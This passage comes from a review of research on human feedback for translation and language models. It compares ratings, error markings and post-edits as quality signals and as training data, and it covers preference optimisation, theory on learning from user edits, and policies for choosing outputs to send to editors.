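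Despite all those ratings, some translations that the post-editor left untouched, giving them an HTER of zero, had poor scores. In one, the post-editor had missed ungrammatical Spanish, so the HTER was wrong. Another translated "A straightforward man" as "a simple man". The raters, who saw a human translation that said "a sincere man", gave it 43%, but it was a reasonable translation, so the HTER was arguably right.

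These disagreements can change which system wins a competition. Graham and colleagues re-ran a 2013 contest between programs that predict translation quality, using data on which HTER and ratings correlated at 0.68. The program that had ranked fifth by its correlation with HTER came first when judged by ratings, and the one that had ranked second fell to seventh.

### Acceptance judgements and edits

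The few comparisons of edits with yes-or-no verdicts show that people often accept a text and still prefer an edited version. In *skLEP*, the Slovak benchmark, three annotators voted on whether machine translations were accurate. Of the 30 translations that an earlier reviewer had picked for editing, the majority judged only 14 inaccurate. The annotators then compared all 30 post-edits with the original drafts and judged 28 to be improvements. So at least 14 of the 16 drafts they had called accurate had a post-edit they considered better.

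The annotators knew which version had been edited, which may have made them generous. But the two answers are compatible, because a post-editor can improve a text that is already good enough. A developer who treats every edit as a rejection would have counted 30 failures here, while the annotators counted 14.

There is a similar gap between ratings and edits for AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from doctors' conversations with patients. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians rated 494 drafts for accuracy, thoroughness and tone on a five-point scale, and reported how much editing each one needed. Only 104 drafts (21%) needed no editing, but 86.6% had one of the top two ratings for accuracy, according to the paper (the counts in its table add up to 84.6%).

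The paper doesn't cross-tabulate ratings and edits, but its totals show that clinicians edited at least 162 notes, a third of the total, that they had rated highly for accuracy, thoroughness and tone. According to the table, 76 notes fell short of the top two ratings for accuracy, 95 for thoroughness and 57 for tone. Even if no note fell short on more than one, 266 did well on all three, and at most 104 of those needed no editing. Most of the edits were small, with 84% of notes needing changes to less than a quarter of the text.

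Neither figure shows what the clinicians changed. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* points out that overall quality ratings give little insight into specific edits or the reasons for them, and that few studies have compared real drafts with the final notes.

### Newer comparisons

Hämmerl and colleagues found a weaker correlation between ratings and edit rates than the older translation research had. Their data came from localisation, the translation of material such as software menus and technical documents for a particular market. They took 317 English segments, each with a German machine translation, an automatic post-edit and a final human post-edit. German-speaking language-technology practitioners used Error Span Annotation to mark the errors in each version and score it.

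People who hadn't made the edits scored the human post-edit higher than the machine translation 61% of the time, lower 14% of the time and the same 25% of the time. They therefore usually agreed that the edits were improvements, but in about four cases out of ten they did not.

The amount of editing was a poor guide to quality. The correlation between the scores and the edit rate was only −0.20 for the machine translations and automatic post-edits. This could be partly because many segments were short, so a single edit could change the rate a lot. The practitioners may also not have recognised some of the problems that the reviewers corrected. Localisation clients require specific terminology and punctuation, and a rater who doesn't know those rules can't tell that an edit was necessary.

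The post-edits contained more information about quality than the edit rate captured. COMET, a model trained to predict human ratings, reached a correlation of 0.40 using the same post-edits as its reference. It can give more weight to changes that affect the meaning than to those that barely matter, while the edit rate counts them all equally.

*Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) compared edit rates with COMET scores on a larger scale, but without human ratings. Two French speakers had produced one final translation of each of about 6,000 English sentences, choosing from nine drafts, five from language models and four from dedicated translation systems.

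COMET and the edit rate ranked the nine sources of drafts in almost the same order, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped. At the level of individual sentences, longer ones had lower COMET scores, with rank correlations between −0.26 and −0.33, but length had almost no relation to the edit rate. Marmonier and colleagues suspect that COMET learned this from human raters, who give longer sentences lower scores because there is more room for errors. An edit rate divides the amount of editing by sentence length, so one serious mistake counts for less in a long sentence.

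The best drafts, from the language model DeepSeek-R1, had an edit rate of 12%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. That gap is probably too large, because a single post-edit favours the draft it started from. The editors also borrowed from the other drafts, which only partly reduces this bias. But choosing DeepSeek's draft was itself a judgement of quality, and the editors often chose it despite the automatic quality scores on their screens, which ranked DeepSeek fifth on average.

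In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), eighteen trained creative writers edited 1,057 passages of fiction and non-fiction from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, then scored both the original and the edited version of each from 1 to 10. Because they scored the original after editing it, writers who had just made many changes had a reason to mark it down. This could make the scores match the amount of editing more closely than if other people had done the scoring.

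Other features of the task could weaken the match. The writers labelled their edits with categories such as cliché, purple prose and lack of detail. Fixing a lack of detail usually means adding text, so a passage that lacks one vivid description could need more editing than a passage with several clichés. The writers could also edit as much as they liked, and the 18 writers surely differed in how much they rewrote and how strictly they scored.

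Some researchers still use the amount of editing as a quality score without collecting any ratings. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised summaries of 100 hospital stays to meet a quality standard. They changed 31.5% of the text in the language model's summaries and 44.8% in those written by physicians, and the paper concludes that the model's summaries were better. Comparing the two percentages is safer than reading either as an error rate, because the editing instructions were the same for both and it is implausible that physicians get nearly half of a summary wrong. But the comparison assumes that the editors made equal numbers of unneeded changes to both kinds of summary. A smooth, uniform style could reduce such changes without making a summary more accurate.

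## What models learn from markings and from post-edits

Developers can also use markings and post-edits to train models. An unneeded edit may do less harm in training than in a quality score. How much a model learns from the feedback depends partly on how developers turn it into a training objective.

### Three training objectives

A translation system or language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and training changes these probabilities. In the formulas below, x is the source text, ŷ is the machine's output, y* is the post-edit, and p(y_t | x, y_<t) is the probability of the token in position t, given the source and all the earlier tokens.

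Supervised fine-tuning treats the post-edit as the right answer and maximises its log-probability, which is the sum over its tokens:

Σ log p(y*_t | x, y*_<t)

The original output plays no part in this. For markings, developers train on the original output instead and give each token a weight, δ_t:

Σ δ_t log p(ŷ_t | x, ŷ_<t)

A positive weight makes a token more likely in that position, and a negative weight makes it less likely. Petrushkov and colleagues gave correct tokens a weight of 1 and tokens marked as errors a weight of 0, so the errors had no effect on the model. Kreutzer and colleagues got better results by giving correct tokens +0.5 and marked tokens −0.5.

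Preference optimisation uses the post-edit and the original as a pair. It measures how much the post-edit has gained on the original since training began:

m = log [p(y* | x) / p_ref(y* | x)] − log [p(ŷ | x) / p_ref(ŷ | x)]

Here p_ref is the probability under the starting model. The best-known version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises −log σ(βm), which keeps falling as m grows. In this formula, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant the developer chooses. A variant called identity preference optimisation (IPO) minimises (m − 1/(2β))², which is lowest when m reaches a fixed target. In both versions, m can grow even while the post-edit becomes less likely, as long as the original's probability falls faster.

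The table shows how each method would use the forest sentence, with the hypothetical marking of "dicker" and the real post-edit.

| Method | Text used | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Es handelte sich um einen dichten Wald | Make all seven words more likely |
| Token weights | Es war ein dicker Wald | Make "dicker" less likely and the other four words more likely |
| Preference optimisation | Both | Make the post-edit gain on the original |

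In preference optimisation, the shared first word, "Es", cancels out because it has the same context in both texts. Everything after it counts, including the stylistic change from "war" to "handelte".

### The 2020 training results

Kreutzer and colleagues used the feedback from their user study to adapt their general-purpose system to TED talks. The system was a recurrent neural network, a design since replaced by the Transformer, and had already been trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs. The researchers trained it further on either 1,035 post-edits or 1,042 markings, then tested the results on 1,043 other sentences from the same talks, using the existing human translations as references. They scored the output with BLEU and METEOR, where higher is better, and translation edit rate (TER), where lower is better. METEOR also gives credit for some inexact matches.

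| Training data | BLEU | TER | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 | 58.6 | 42.7 |
| All post-edits | 24.6 | 57.4 | 44.7 |
| A fifth of the post-edits | 24.1 | 57.9 | 44.2 |
| Markings, weights 0 and 1 | 24.4 | 57.5 | 44.0 |
| Markings, weights −0.5 and +0.5 | 24.6 | 57.4 | 44.2 |
| Random markings | 24.1 | 58.1 | 43.5 |
| Post-edits, one weight per sentence | 24.6 | 57.4 | 44.7 |
| Markings, one weight per sentence | 24.5 | 57.6 | 43.8 |

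Markings and post-edits both raised BLEU by 0.7 points, and they differed significantly only on METEOR. Since post-editing took about five times as long, a fifth of the post-edits took roughly as much effort as all the markings. At equal effort, markings did better on BLEU and TER and tied on METEOR.

The researchers also trained models on subsets of different sizes and concluded that markings became more efficient than post-edits after about 20,000 seconds (5.5 hours) of annotation. That threshold is hard to interpret because marking all 1,042 sentences, at roughly ten seconds each, would take only about three hours.

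These automatic scores may underrate the model trained on post-edits. If it learned to make the same unnecessary changes as the annotators, its translations would differ more from the references without being worse. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore had three bilingual raters compare a sample of each model's translations with those of the original system.

| Training data | Better than the original | Equal | Worse |
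|---|---|---|---|
| Markings | 43.0% | 21.0% | 36.4% |
| Post-edits | 49.1% | 16.1% | 34.7% |

Translations better than the original system's outnumbered worse ones by 14 percentage points after training on post-edits, but by only 7 after training on markings. The sample had 120 translations per model, so the smaller lead could easily be chance. The paper emphasises that both models did at least as well as the original system about 64–65% of the time, but this figure includes ties.

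The study gives reasonable evidence that markings can improve a model, but weaker evidence that they work as well as post-edits. It tested a small amount of feedback on a system that made many obvious errors. A current model makes fewer errors, and correcting those that remain may require more specific feedback.

### Whether the location of an error matters

The 2020 results of Kreutzer and colleagues give surprisingly little support for the argument that markings solve credit assignment by showing which parts of an output are wrong. When the team replaced the separate token weights with a single weight for the whole sentence, models trained on post-edits scored no lower, and models trained on markings lost only 0.1 BLEU.

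It isn't clear how that weight was applied. The paper defines it as the number of marked or corrected words divided by the length of the output, so it rises with the number of errors. If it was used to reward the original outputs, the system would have learned most from its worst translations. The forest sentence would get a weight of 0.2 from the marking and 0.6 from the post-edit, while a perfect sentence would get zero and have no effect.

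The researchers may have meant the share of correct words. Their description of the training method refers to a teacher who marks the correct parts, although the annotators marked the errors. Or they may have applied the weight to the corrected text for post-edits. The formula would then make sense, because the most heavily corrected sentences would count most. This would also help explain why this model's scores match those from ordinary post-edit training on all three measures. But the model would still have seen every correction, so the result wouldn't show that one score per sentence is enough.

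This second explanation can't apply to markings, which have no corrected text. If the weight for markings was the share of correct words, it worked almost as well as separate weights because annotators flagged only 12.5% of the words. In a typical 17-word sentence, both methods give about 15 words a positive weight and differ only in how they treat the other two.

Random markings produced a smaller gain than real ones, which suggests that penalising the wrong words does some harm. However, the random method marked each word with a probability of 50%, about four times the annotators' rate, so it may have done worse because it penalised so many words rather than the wrong ones. A fairer test would have marked as many words at random as the annotators did.

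In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence for the value of error locations. They trained a 602-million-parameter Transformer using professional translators' error annotations on about 28,000 English–German and 31,000 Chinese–English translations by systems from past competitions.

Their method treats the text before the first error as correct and trains the model to reproduce it. It penalises each error by severity, with a weight of 0.1 for minor punctuation errors, 1 for other minor errors and 5 for major ones. Correct words after the first error have no effect, because a model that had avoided the error would be continuing from a different text. In the forest sentence, "Wald" would receive no reward. A tool like onPanda, in which annotators correct only the first wrong token, already collects most of the data this method needs.

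The penalty also differs from the 2020 version:

−w log(1 − p_span)

Here w is the severity weight and p_span is the probability of the whole error span. Under the 2020 objective, the model can improve its score without limit by making a marked token less likely. With this formula, the penalty fades to zero once the error is unlikely enough. Because the formula uses the whole span, the model can also reduce the probability of only some of its tokens. Suppose the error is "disguise" and the model splits it into "dis" and "guise". The mistake is starting with "dis", since "guise" is a good way to continue from there.

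For English–German, this method significantly outperformed all the alternatives, including fine-tuning on error-free translations, DPO on better and worse translations, and a sentence-level version that penalised a whole translation if it contained any error. For Chinese–English, it was always in the top group but not always a clear winner. Knowing where the errors were seems to have helped, at least in one language pair. However, the sentence-level version was rather crude because it treated a comma error like a serious mistranslation, and a graded score for each sentence might have done better.

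Zhang and colleagues evaluated the models with two automatic measures. Only one was trained on the same annotations, which could lead it to favour a model trained to avoid the annotated errors.

In *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits*, Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025) found that locating corrections within post-edits helped. Their company dictionary lists 27 German translations of "transfer", for uses such as moving goods, sending data or forwarding a phone call. They collected 123,518 cases in which a machine had used one dictionary translation and a post-editor had changed it to another.

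Ordinary fine-tuning on these post-edits raised the share of correctly translated terms from 36.1% to 53.7%. The researchers then tried several kinds of further training, some based only on the tokens that made up a term. The table also gives COMET scores for overall quality.

| Further training | Correct terms | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 83.14 |
| Fine-tuning and preference optimisation on whole sentences | 54.6% | 82.65 |
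| Fine-tuning on terms only | 56.1% | 82.74 |
| Fine-tuning on whole sentences, preference optimisation on terms | 55.6% | 83.15 |
| All four objectives | 56.3% | 83.03 |

Focusing on the terms helped more than applying both methods to whole sentences. Training on terms alone reduced overall quality slightly, but adding whole-sentence training largely prevented this. All these gains are small compared with the 17.6 points from ordinary fine-tuning. The highest achievable score may also be well below 100% because, as Berger and colleagues note, post-editors don't all choose the same term.

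### Post-edits as preference pairs

Supervised fine-tuning ignores the text the editor rejected. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger and colleagues tested whether this loses useful information. They trained Tower-Base, an open multilingual language model, on German and Russian post-edits from earlier translation competitions.

The table shows the quality of the resulting translations, as estimated by XCOMET-XXL, and how often the model gave the human post-edit a higher average probability per token than the original draft. The second measure excludes unedited drafts. "Combined objective" means the sum of the IPO and supervised objectives.

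| Training | German quality | German post-edit more likely | Russian quality | Russian post-edit more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75 | 57.8% | 65.07 | 59.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97.01 | 61.7% | 93.55 | 57.2% |
| IPO | 97.18 | 68.3% | 72.90 | 62.3% |
| Supervised, then IPO | 97.48 | 69.9% | 94.40 | 63.0% |
| Supervised, then combined objective | 97.57 | 69.3% | 94.76 | 68.4% |

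Supervised fine-tuning made the post-edits more likely, but it also made the rejected drafts more likely, even though they were not in the training data. A draft and its post-edit usually share most of their words, so training on one affects the probability of the other. In Russian, where the texts were especially similar, the drafts' probability rose more than the post-edits' did. The model's preference for the post-edits weakened slightly, although that change could be due to chance.

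Adding preference optimisation widened the gap and gave the best quality scores in both languages. The best models scored higher than the human post-edits, which scored 97.01 in German and 93.78 in Russian. But preference optimisation worked poorly in place of supervised training when the model couldn't yet do the task. The untrained model often translated its instructions into Russian instead of the sentence it was given. IPO improved the model's preference between the two texts but didn't reliably teach it to produce either.

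The size of IPO's target may have mattered too. The researchers set β to 0.1, which makes the target for m equal to 5. On the test data, the average gap per token never widened by more than about 0.3. If the objective used the same per-token averages, as the 2025 follow-up indicates, the model was always far from the target and training kept pushing to widen the gap. The researchers saw in the follow-up that a distant target could overwhelm the supervised objective, so they changed the formula to limit how hard it pushed.

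They had no human ratings and used a smaller version of XCOMET to decide when to stop training, which gives some reason to doubt the exact scores. However, supervised training followed by preference optimisation also scored better on MetricX, a separate automatic measure.

Berger and colleagues argue that raising the probability of the drafts is harmful because a draft that needed correction must have been wrong, but the studies of unneeded changes suggest that editors also change text that was already correct. If a quarter of the edits replace correct text, preference optimisation will also teach the model to avoid some good wording. This may do little harm if the replacement is equally good, but it could narrow the model's style or teach it one editor's habits.

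### Training a strong model on old post-edits

Companies often collect post-edits for years and replace their translation system several times in that period. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the new system's translations are already better than the post-edited translations of the old one. They trained the language model GPT-OSS 120B on Amazon's post-edits of older systems' translations into Hindi and Turkish.

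Those post-edits still resembled the drafts the editors had started from. In Hindi, 55% were closer to the old system's output and 24% were closer to the new model's. Copying them could therefore teach the new model some of the old system's weaknesses.

The researchers selected about 24,000 Hindi examples in which editors had made the style more modern and conversational or fixed the punctuation. They used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check the results for seven kinds of problem, including errors in style, fluency and accuracy. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of segments that passed, along with BLEU scores against the human post-edits.

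| Training | All seven checks | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 37.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +1.8 | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | 45.8 |
| DPO | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | 39.1 |
| StalePO without its token-level limit | +7.4 | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | 41.0 |
| StalePO | +14.9 | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | 36.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model's translations much more similar to the post-edits but barely improved the share that passed every check. DPO did no better. StalePO, the researchers' own method, had the best overall result but the lowest BLEU score, so a developer who judged these models by their similarity to the post-edits would have chosen the wrong one.

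StalePO tends to make both the draft and the post-edit less likely, but it lowers the draft's probability more. The model can therefore learn from the difference between them without copying either. Two safeguards keep the model from getting worse in other ways: a penalty if a translation it produced before training becomes less likely, and a limit on how much its probabilities change at each token.

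The post-edits seem to have taught the model to be more conversational, and it went further than the editors had. For example, the old post-edits used a formal Hindi word for "enter", while the trained model used a Hindi spelling of the English word, as the company's style guide required.

Dhaipule and colleagues say all three parts of the method are necessary. The table doesn't fully support this, since the version without the token-level limit still achieved half the gain, but none of the parts helped much alone.

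Professional translators checked 2,000 of the Hindi segments and found a similar overall improvement of 13.8 points. They also confirmed that accuracy had fallen, by 3.5 points, mainly because the model left some phrases untranslated. Company policy prevented the researchers from giving the actual pass rates, so readers can't tell how good the translations were before or after training.

For Turkish, where the researchers didn't select particular kinds of edit, StalePO improved the overall pass rate by 4.6 points, while DPO again made almost no difference. Human translators didn't check those results.

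These experiments help explain why supervised fine-tuning on post-edits works well in some studies and poorly in others. In the 2024 experiments, the post-edits scored higher than the untrained model's own translations, so training on them helped. At Amazon, the model's translations were already better than most of the post-edits. A developer should therefore compare the current model's output with the old post-edits before training on them, ideally with raters who don't know which is which.

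### Having a model correct the marked words

Developers can also ask a language model to turn markings into corrections. In a study of software documentation, Berger and colleagues gave models a translation with professional translators' error marks and asked for a corrected version. Each prompt included five similar examples with their marks and a human translation. For comparison, the models also tried to correct the translations without marks.

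| Model and prompt | Marked words changed | Unmarked words changed | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 13B, no marks | 7.3% | 1.8% | 29.8 |
| Llama 13B, marks | 14.8% | 3.6% | 30.1 |
| GPT-3.5, no marks | 76.7% | 15.9% | 39.1 |
| GPT-3.5, marks | 78.4% | 13.9% | 39.3 |

Llama had written the drafts itself and usually left them unchanged. The marks doubled the share of bad words it changed, but it still left about 85% of them as they were. Among the 100 sentences with the most changes to marked words, the researchers judged 67% of Llama's corrections successful with marks and 32% without. That sample favours sentences in which Llama changed marked words, so its success rate would probably be lower on the full set.

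GPT-3.5 already changed most of the marked words without seeing the translators' marks. Seeing the marks mainly led it to change fewer of the unmarked words. Current language models are far stronger than either of these, so they might need even less help finding ordinary errors. Marks could still be useful when the problem depends on something the model doesn't know, such as a company's preferred term. The improvements in BLEU were small, and the researchers didn't report whether they were statistically significant.

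CH-Wang and colleagues trained a model on corrections it had made from people's marks. Annotators marked the spans they liked and disliked in answers written by Llama 3.1 8B. The model then rewrote the disliked spans one at a time, given the annotators' reasons and the document the answer was supposed to draw on.

Each rewrite produced a preference pair, with the new version as the better answer. The 277 annotated answers yielded 1,303 pairs. The researchers compared this method with several others, including standard training on people's preferences between two complete answers. Four people made 263 comparisons of the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts. The researchers converted these comparisons into Elo ratings, in which a larger gap means the higher-rated model should win more often.

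| Training data | Human-judged Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on final rewrites | 1377 |
| A/B choices between complete answers | 1465 |
| First rewrite only, paired with the original | 1525 |
| Final rewrite, paired with the original | 1612 |
| Stepwise rewrites, 277 pairs | 1620 |
| Stepwise rewrites, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 |

The gap of 169 points between stepwise rewrites and A/B choices means that the stepwise model should win about 73% of the time. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points, which corresponds to winning between 51% and 81% of comparisons, so the advantage could be narrow or very large. An automatic judge based on GPT-4 found an even larger gap, 1629 against 1376, using many more comparisons.

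The span feedback added only 9% to the annotation time. The model trained with it reached an Elo rating of 1634, which should be compared with the A/B model's 1465. A footnote in the paper attributes to the extra time only the rise from 1612 to 1634, which makes the benefit look much smaller. But the model rated 1612 also learned from span feedback, so its data took just as long to collect.

CH-Wang and colleagues also say that their approach is more than nine times faster per training pair, because one annotated pair of answers yields about ten pairs for training. That figure probably overstates the advantage. Cutting the number of stepwise pairs from 1,303 to 277 lowered the rating by only 14 points, which could be due to chance. The extra pairs came from the same answers and may have added little new information.

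The annotators barely agreed on which spans to mark, yet the training still worked. The 2020 markings also improved a model, despite an alpha of only 0.20. People can therefore disagree about what to mark and still provide useful training data. If two annotators flag different real faults, the model can benefit from fixing both.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the human marks, because the researchers didn't also have Llama rewrite its answers without them. A model may improve an answer just by rewriting it. The study also had no post-editing group, so it can't show whether marking plus a model's rewrites is as good as post-editing. The researchers acknowledge that a method that helps an 8-billion-parameter model may not help a frontier model.

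### Four feedback formats for video descriptions

Shahriari and colleagues directly compared marking with correction, using the feedback on video descriptions from their user study. They trained two vision-language models to decide whether a description matched a clip. The table shows each model's accuracy with people's original feedback and with a version that Llama 3 rewrote as a full description.

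| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, original | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, rewritten | Video-LLaVA, original | Video-LLaVA, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | – | 40% | – |
| Yes or no | 80% | 78% | 65% | 26% |
| Wrong words selected | 80% | 76% | 57% | 39% |
| Wrong words replaced | 84% | 85% | 68% | 82% |
| Free text | 90% | – | 75% | – |

Free text did best among the original formats, followed by replacing the incorrect words. Selecting the incorrect words was no better than a yes-or-no answer, and for Video-LLaVA it was worse. Shahriari and colleagues suggest that people may have selected words by mistake or disagreed about which ones were incorrect, while a yes-or-no answer was less likely to cause confusion.

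The test used only ten clips, so a few difficult ones could change the ranking. The models' prompts also included the user's feedback. In one example, the prompt included the user's "NO" answer to whether the description was correct, followed by the same question for the model. If the test prompts had this format too, a model could score well by repeating the user's answer without using the video. The experiment may therefore show how well models can interpret each kind of feedback, rather than how much they learn from it.

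Rewriting the feedback helped when people had supplied the correct words and hurt when they had only identified a problem. CH-Wang and colleagues' model did successfully rewrite marked text without supplied corrections, but it also had the annotators' reasons and the source document. Llama 3 had to rewrite a video description from text alone. If someone flagged "bags of books" as wrong, nothing in the text showed that the person in the video was carrying paper towels.

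## What theory says about learning from edits and choosing what to edit

The training experiments don't settle when a developer should copy an edited text and when to contrast it with the draft. Two theoretical papers from 2026 address that question, as well as which outputs are worth sending to an editor. Their answers depend on assumptions about how people edit, and neither paper's main experiments used human editors.

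### Three signals in one edit

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, study what a model can learn from people who edit its responses for their own use, as in a writing assistant. They point out that each edit contains three signals:

- a target text, for supervised fine-tuning
- a preference pair, made up of the edited text and the draft it replaced
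- a cost, which is the edit distance between the two.

A developer can train a separate model to predict how much editing a response will need, then use reinforcement learning to favor responses predicted to need little editing.

Each signal leaves something out. The edit cost measures how much the user changed but not what they wrote. The target text doesn't include the rejected draft. The preference pair carries no information when the user changes nothing, because the two texts are identical. Still, one edit supplies both a rating and a comparison, which *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats as separate types of feedback.

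### How the theory assumes people edit

The theory starts by defining an ideal model. For a given prompt, let p_ref(a) be the probability that the starting model writes response a, and let c(a) be the average amount of editing users do when they receive it. Then:

p_ideal(a) ∝ p_ref(a) · exp(−c(a) / β)

The ideal model tends to produce responses that need little editing, but it stays fairly close to the starting model. The constant β controls how close. This definition measures quality by how much users edit, so it does not penalise a false statement that no user ever corrects.

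The main assumption, which Misra and colleagues call the balance equation, concerns the direction of edits. If q(a → b) is the probability that a user who receives a turns it into b, then:

q(a → b) / q(b → a) = p_ideal(b) / p_ideal(a)

Suppose the ideal model would write "Es war ein dichter Wald" nine times as often as "Es war ein dicker Wald". Users who receive the "dicker" version must then change it to "dichter" nine times as often as users who receive the "dichter" version change it to "dicker". If the ideal model would write two phrasings equally often, users must swap them equally often in both directions. The assumption therefore allows edits that reflect taste, as long as they balance in this way.

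The second assumption is that, for every draft, the user has a probability of at least γ of turning it into the single best response. One round of editing therefore moves the overall mix of texts closer to the ideal. If γ is 0.3, editing reduces the total variation distance by at least 30%. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to any set of responses.

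Misra and colleagues use an example with N possible responses to show that both assumptions can hold together. The user chooses the best response with probability γ + (1 − γ)/N and each of the others with probability (1 − γ)/N. With ten responses and γ = 0.5, the user chooses the best one 55% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. These probabilities don't depend on the model's draft, whereas real post-editors keep much of the machine's wording and structure.

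### What the three guarantees require

The paper proves one theorem for each signal. All three assume that the model being trained is flexible enough to represent the ideal one.

| Signal | Main requirements | Most useful when |
|---|---|---|
| Target text | The balance equation and a high enough γ | Users edit thoroughly, or the starting model is already close to ideal |
| Preference pair | The balance equation, and pairs that cover the kinds of response the trained model will write | Users improve drafts only partly |
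| Cost | A starting model that already writes good responses fairly often, and costs that are easy to predict | The amount of editing depends on something simple |

With enough edits, supervised fine-tuning gets close to the ideal model, but a gap remains that grows with (1 − γ) times the starting model's distance from the ideal. Collecting more edits of the same model's drafts doesn't close this gap, because the model learns to imitate text that users have edited only once.

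A developer can close the gap by retraining the model, collecting edits of its new drafts and repeating the process. Each round multiplies the gap by at most 1 − γ, apart from error due to limited data. Ignoring that error, ten rounds with γ = 0.2 would cut the gap to at most about 11% of its original size. Misra and colleagues proved a guarantee for this repeated process but didn't test it.

Preference optimisation has no such gap. Its usual justification assumes that the chance of preferring b to a depends on the difference in their costs. In edit data, a pair containing a and b can arise in two ways: the model writes a and the user changes it to b, or the reverse. The share of these pairs that favour b is:

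p_ref(a) q(a → b) / [p_ref(a) q(a → b) + p_ref(b) q(b → a)]

Substituting the balance equation and the definition of the ideal model cancels out the starting model's probabilities and leaves σ((c(a) − c(b)) / β), the form that preference optimisation needs. The size of γ doesn't matter here, so users can fix one problem and leave four others.

However, this guarantee can require far more data. The number of examples in the theorem grows with 1/σ′(−V)², where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function σ and V limits how far training can shift the model's log-probabilities. Raising V from 1 to 5 multiplies that number by about 870, if nothing else changes.

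The cost-based method doesn't use the edited text, so it doesn't need the balance equation. But it learns only from drafts the starting model wrote, so good responses can't be too rare among them. If the ideal model always gave a response that the starting model writes 10% of the time, the relevant factor in the theorem would be 10, and if the starting model wrote it 1% of the time, the factor would be 100.

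These theorems give amounts of data that are sufficient but may not be necessary, so a method with a weaker guarantee can still do better in practice.

### The test with simulated users

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, created the two tasks that Misra and colleagues adapted: summarising documents and writing emails from notes. The simulated user has a hidden style preference for each type of document, such as brief bullet points with parallel structure for Wikipedia pages. The model has to learn these preferences from the user's edits.

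In the 2026 experiments, the language model Qwen3 32B played the user and edited drafts by a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. A thorough user applied every hidden preference relevant to the document, while a partial user applied a random selection. For each kind of user, the researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails. After training, each model wrote 200 responses per task for a thorough user.

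The table shows the mean edit distance divided by the length of the draft. Lower is better, and a value above 1 means there were more edits than the draft had words. The column headings show which kind of user supplied the training edits.

| Training | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
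| Preference optimisation | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results for summaries fit the first theorem well. Supervised fine-tuning helped a lot when the training edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial. For emails, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

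In theory, preference optimisation should also cope better with partial edits, and it did beat supervised fine-tuning in both tasks. For summaries, though, the evidence is weak. The supervised result of 0.93 had a standard deviation of 0.19 across three runs. When a different language model simulated the user at test time, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.77 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.78 for preference optimisation. The advantage for emails remained, at 0.30 against 0.39.

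The theory doesn't explain why preference optimisation on thorough edits made summaries worse than no training at all. One possible practical cause is that models trained with preference optimisation or the combined loss tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off each response once it had repeated 200 characters in a row, but any remaining repetition would still add to the edits. They also chose the training settings by how well the model predicted held-out edits, which may have been a poor guide for this method.

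The combined loss, which adds the supervised and preference objectives, was clearly best for summaries, and a similar combination was clearly best in Berger and colleagues' translation experiments. For emails with partial edits, however, the combined loss did no better than the untrained model.

The last row of the table shows a safeguard against choosing the wrong method. The system tries each trained model and favours whichever has needed the least editing so far, with some allowance for models it has tried less often. Misra and colleagues report that this safeguard had the smallest worst-case gap from the best method, though the gap was only negligibly smaller than the combined loss's (0.159 against 0.161).

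They didn't run the cost-based method because it was difficult to implement, so the third theorem remains untested.

Gao and colleagues' own method uses the same edits without retraining the model. GPT-4 describes the user's preferences in words, based on earlier edits, and adds the description to later prompts. The best versions reduced total editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. The share of responses that the simulated user left unedited rose only slightly, so a developer who tracked only that share would have missed much of the improvement.

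### Choosing which outputs to send to an editor

Misra and colleagues assume that a user looks at every response. *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions* (Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that has too many outputs to check them all, so it can send only some to an editor, who confirms or changes each one. The editor could be a human expert, a stronger model or the same model with more time and tools.

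The company can waste the editor's time on outputs that turn out to be fine, or skip outputs that the editor would have changed. Mirrokni and colleagues look for the policy that leaves the lowest edit rate among skipped outputs, given a budget and a limit on the share of reviewed outputs that the editor merely confirms. They prove that the best policy is to send an output when:

P(edit) > t + k × cost

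P(edit) is the probability that the editor would change the output. The base threshold t is the same for every output, and k sets how much the threshold rises for more expensive reviews. If the budget isn't a constraint, k is zero.

The proof also shows that t equals the edit rate among the skipped outputs if the limit on confirmations isn't a constraint. Ignoring cost, an output is then worth sending if it is more likely to need an edit than the average skipped one. A stricter limit raises t. If the editor may confirm at most 40% of the outputs they review, t can rise as far as 0.6.

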